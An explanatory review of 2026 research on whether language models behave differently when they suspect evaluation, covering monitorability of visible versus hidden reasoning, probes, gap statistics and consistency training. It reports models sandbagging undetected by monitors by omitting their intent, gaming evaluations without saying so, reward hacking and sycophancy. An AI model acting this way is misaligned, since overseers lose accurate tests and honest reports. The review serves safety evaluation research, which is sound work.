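An outsider who can't see a model's hidden reasoning can ask it to reason in its answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this substitute on six open and proprietary reasoning models. Recurring differences between the hidden reasoning and the reasoning in the answer included how much the model talked to itself, checked its work and backtracked. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy. The differences grew on harder questions and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which is when reading the reasoning is most useful for monitoring.

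Visible reasoning was also less useful than the hidden trace for catching misconduct. In sandbagging experiments where the models knew about the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4 underperformed without detection 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its hidden trace. This was mainly because the visible reasoning selectively left out the intent to sandbag. Monitors were also much worse at detecting that a model was following a hint when the model reasoned in its visible output.

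OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a space where the model isn't penalised for what it writes. These results fit that description, since training does shape visible answers for their readers. The gap might be smaller for models that don't expect to be monitored. An admission of misconduct in visible reasoning is still useful evidence, but the absence of an admission is less reassuring there than it would be in the hidden trace.

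### What a second output adds

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that policies that behave the same way in a test can behave very differently outside it. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of cases everywhere, while another misbehaves in 2% of tests and 10% of real uses. No number of test outputs can distinguish them, but outputs on prompts that look like real use can, even if neither model ever writes down whether it thinks it is being tested.

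In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about model failures in general, writing that many are difficult or impossible to detect without considering how responses to different inputs relate to each other. GPT-3.5's conflicting arguments about oil spills were an example.

Comparing outputs recovers only part of what honest reasoning could provide. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats a difference between outputs as a change in behaviour under a change in framing, which is not the same as strategic intent. A model might refuse more often in tests because it wants to pass them, or because exam-like wording makes it more formal and cautious. In either case, a developer needs to know about the difference to judge whether test results predict behaviour in deployment, but explaining it requires other evidence.

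### Type hints after the remarks are gone

The clearest demonstration is in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models that, like the one in UK AISI's type-hint experiment, had been trained to add type hints to Python code more often in evaluations. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detected mention of evaluation remained, then compared how often the models used type hints in response to matched evaluation and deployment prompts.

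The gap was still 7.0 percentage points in their main model, a version of Nemotron, and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. A monitor looking for remarks about evaluation would have missed this gap, because it would have found nothing in either model's reasoning. One model may have learned the habit more strongly than the other, so the two figures don't show that smaller models hide more. Some remarks may have been too indirect for the researchers to detect.

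In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua switched off the model's reasoning and found the same pattern as UK AISI, although they had to discard 17% of the answers because the model reasoned anyway. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports similar evidence from the internals of another specially trained model. Strengthening an internal signal for recognising evaluations made that model behave more as it did in tests, without a proportional rise in remarks about being tested.

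In all these experiments, the researchers knew which feature of the output to compare because they had implanted the habit. A developer looking for evaluation gaming has to guess which behaviors might change, and the comparison will miss any that nobody thought to measure.

Measuring a model's internal state might remove the need to guess. Montoya and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish evaluation from deployment. The probes still worked after the remarks were gone, scoring 0.81 on Nemotron and 0.71 on Qwen3.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

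*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a harder test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested three families of methods, and the best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four benchmarks. On one benchmark, all three were close to chance. Methods that read activations therefore can't yet replace comparing outputs, although they may eventually show why the outputs differ.

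### Measuring the gap

In an invented example, a developer gives a model the same tasks with two framings and collects 500 responses to each. The model misbehaves in 10 responses to the test-like prompts (2%) and 50 responses to the deployment-like prompts (10%). The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.10 × 0.90/500) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 11 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

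If the framing is the only difference, at least 80% of the misconduct on the deployment-like prompts depended on it. Bürger and colleagues used the same calculation for the influence of a patient's sex on a diagnosis.

The standard error is accurate only if the responses are independent. If they come from 50 tasks with ten attempts each, attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. With a correlation of 0.3 between those attempts, the standard error nearly doubles. Detecting a small gap also takes far more data. If the rates were 2% and 3%, the standard error with 500 responses per framing would be about 1 point, as large as the gap itself. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take 8,000 independent responses per framing.

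The developer also has to rule out sensitivity to wording. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* proposes adding a neutral framing and paraphrases of each prompt. If paraphrasing the test-like prompts changes the rate by 6 points, an 8-point gap between test-like and deployment prompts is much weaker evidence that the model is responding to signs of a test. In the paper's pilot study of four open-weight model families, OLMo-3 was the only one whose instruction-tuned model refused more under evaluation framing than under deployment framing. Its base model, before instruction tuning, showed the opposite pattern. Further training may therefore change the direction of a gap as well as its size.

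### Prompts that do not look like tests

Prompts that convincingly imitate deployment are hard to write. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were deployed still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. With no system prompt, the probabilities were similar or higher. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the probabilities by 13 to 27 percentage points, so researchers' writing style can reveal that a prompt is a test.

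The model trained to write § did so in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions. Telling it that it was deployed reduced this only to 98.3%, while telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced it to 0.1%. The two statements differ because a deployed model can still receive test questions.

When a model mistakes deployment-like prompts for tests, the measured gap is too small. Suppose the model in the worked example mistakes 40% of the deployment-like prompts for tests and misbehaves in 2% of those. To produce an overall rate of 10%, it must misbehave in about 15% of the prompts it takes for real use. The gap between its misbehavior rates when it suspects a test and when it doesn't is then about 13 points instead of the measured 8.

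Developers can instead build tests from real tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes summarising tasks from UK AISI's own use of the coding tool Claude Code and running them in a test environment. This helps show whether the task or the environment makes the model suspect it is being tested. A real task that looks like a test will probably look like one in deployment too, so the model's conduct on it can still be representative. Suspicion caused only by the test environment is the greater problem because it would not arise in deployment.

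Using many different framings also helps. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that changing how a prompt announces an evaluation or a deployment can change how models rank. Adding more test questions did not solve this, but averaging over more framings did. The study measured internal probes rather than behaviour, but behavioural comparisons involve the same arbitrary choice of prompts.

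### Training the two rates together

A developer who finds a gap can try to close it with consistency training. RMCT, which matches how often an outcome occurs, suits this problem better than methods that copy a whole response, because no prompt is certain to be free of signs of a test. The result depends on the target. If training works perfectly and carries over to real use, the rates in the worked example become:

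| Target | Misconduct in tests | Misconduct in deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 2% | 10% | Tests make the model look safer than it is |
| Deployment rate | 10% | 10% | Tests become representative, but the model is no better |
| Test rate | 2% | 2% | Tests become representative and the model improves |
| Mean of the two | 6% | 6% | Tests become representative and the model improves somewhat |

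Training towards the deployment rate means rewarding misconduct in tests. Under the RMCT formula, a response that misbehaves on a test-like prompt receives about +0.08, while one that behaves well receives slightly less than zero. This training lets the developer see the 10% rate and reduce it with ordinary safety training. Equal rates alone don't show that a model is safe, since a model that misbehaves equally often everywhere is also consistent.

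Training towards the test rate, the more obvious target, carries a greater risk of false reassurance. If the model improves only on the deployment-like prompts used in training, it will misbehave on 2% of both kinds of prompt in the laboratory but still in 10% of real uses, and comparing the two kinds of prompt will no longer reveal the gap. Training towards the deployment rate can also fail to generalise, in which case new tests will still understate misbehaviour. With either target, the developer needs to check the result on tasks and framings not used in training.

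RMCT gets little training signal when misconduct is rare. If 2% of responses contain misconduct, about 8% of prompts will produce none in 128 responses, and every response to those prompts then earns a reward of zero. At a rate of 0.1%, this happens for 88% of prompts. The most serious misconduct may be too rare for this training to correct without a way to produce it more often.

The deployment rate that the tests are supposed to match can also change, because teaching a model to misbehave in tests might make it misbehave more in deployment. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that pulls that rate back to its original value. They didn't need it in their sycophancy experiments. They leave evaluation gaming to future work, so the outcomes in the table are still predictions.

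### What the model may still believe

A model can behave consistently and still suspect that it is being tested. Elstner, one of the researchers who developed RMCT, expects that this kind of training could produce a model that is "basically always eval aware" on the training prompts. It would treat even the deployment-like prompts as tests and behave the same way on all of them, so the rates would match and training would have nothing left to correct. The model could still behave differently in real use, where it might not suspect a test.

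He also worries about applying BCT to signs that the model is being tested. BCT would train the model to leave these signs out of its reasoning, as it does with users' hints, and this could teach the model to hide what it knows about its situation.

A model loses little by ignoring a user's opinion on a factual question, because the opinion is irrelevant to the answer. A sign that the model is being tested, however, is true information about its circumstances. Elstner suggests this as a reason to treat the two cues differently, but isn't sure the distinction holds, because in both cases the developer has decided that the cue shouldn't affect the model's behavior.

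He proposes rewarding only the final action, as RMCT does, but feedback spillover could still make the model mention tests less often in its reasoning. That would be a serious loss even if outsiders can't read the reasoning, because the developer usually can, and these remarks are one of the developer's best warnings of evaluation gaming. The loss is smaller for a model that already writes almost no reasoning.

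### Effects on models that already misbehave

Consistency training can also strengthen problems other than the one it targets. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 open-weight models that they had trained to misbehave. Two of the methods were BCT and ACT. The other five train a model on answers it generates itself, such as its most confident answer or a revised draft.

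The table shows how often misconduct fell across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points with ACT and BCT.

| Type of misconduct | Runs in which it fell | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misconduct learned from narrow bad examples | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

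The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict the earlier studies in which BCT and ACT reduced it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Their deliberately sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, so training reinforced those answers. Across the methods, the rise was concentrated in base models, averaging 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and disappearing in the instruction-tuned versions. BCT's increase was not statistically significant.

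Some of the benefits may have little to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own ordinary answers, without selecting or revising them, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy did not rise. This suggests that retraining on self-generated text can reduce reward hacking, and that selecting or revising the answers can increase sycophancy.

They propose that consistency training suppresses fragile habits and strengthens stable ones. Reward hacks varied widely between responses, whereas sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. If this is right, the training could also strengthen a stable strategy of deceiving evaluators, but the study did not test deception. The results may also not carry over to larger models, since training increased reward hacking instead of reducing it in exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

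Harmful compliance also increased on StrongREJECT, a separate set of dangerous requests. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend searching for failures after consistency training as well as before it. A developer who checked only for the targeted misconduct could miss an increase in other harmful behavior.

### A consistency-trained copy as a warning

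One proposal avoids these risks to users by leaving the released model unchanged. The developer trains a separate copy towards the deployment rate, then runs both models on the same evaluation. If the original misbehaves in 2% of responses and the copy in 9%, the original may be behaving better because it recognises that it is being tested, so the developer can examine that evaluation more closely.

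The comparison doesn't require access to either model's reasoning, and BCT and RMCT don't require internal activations, so an outside evaluator could in principle make the copy through a service that allows sampling and fine-tuning. The evaluator would still need a good set of prompts like those the model gets in deployment and a reliable way to recognise misconduct.

A difference between the two models does not prove evaluation gaming, because training the copy to misbehave in tests may have made it more willing to misbehave in general. A second copy, trained on pairs of identical prompts like the controls in the sycophancy experiments, would help show how much of the difference comes from the extra training itself.

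Agreement between the models is harder to interpret, because the original may have no tendency to game evaluations, or the copy's training may not have carried over to that tendency. Keeping the copy separate also leaves in place whatever taught the original to behave differently in tests. Adding consistency training to the released model would work against that influence without removing it, and the model might learn to be consistent only where the developer checks.
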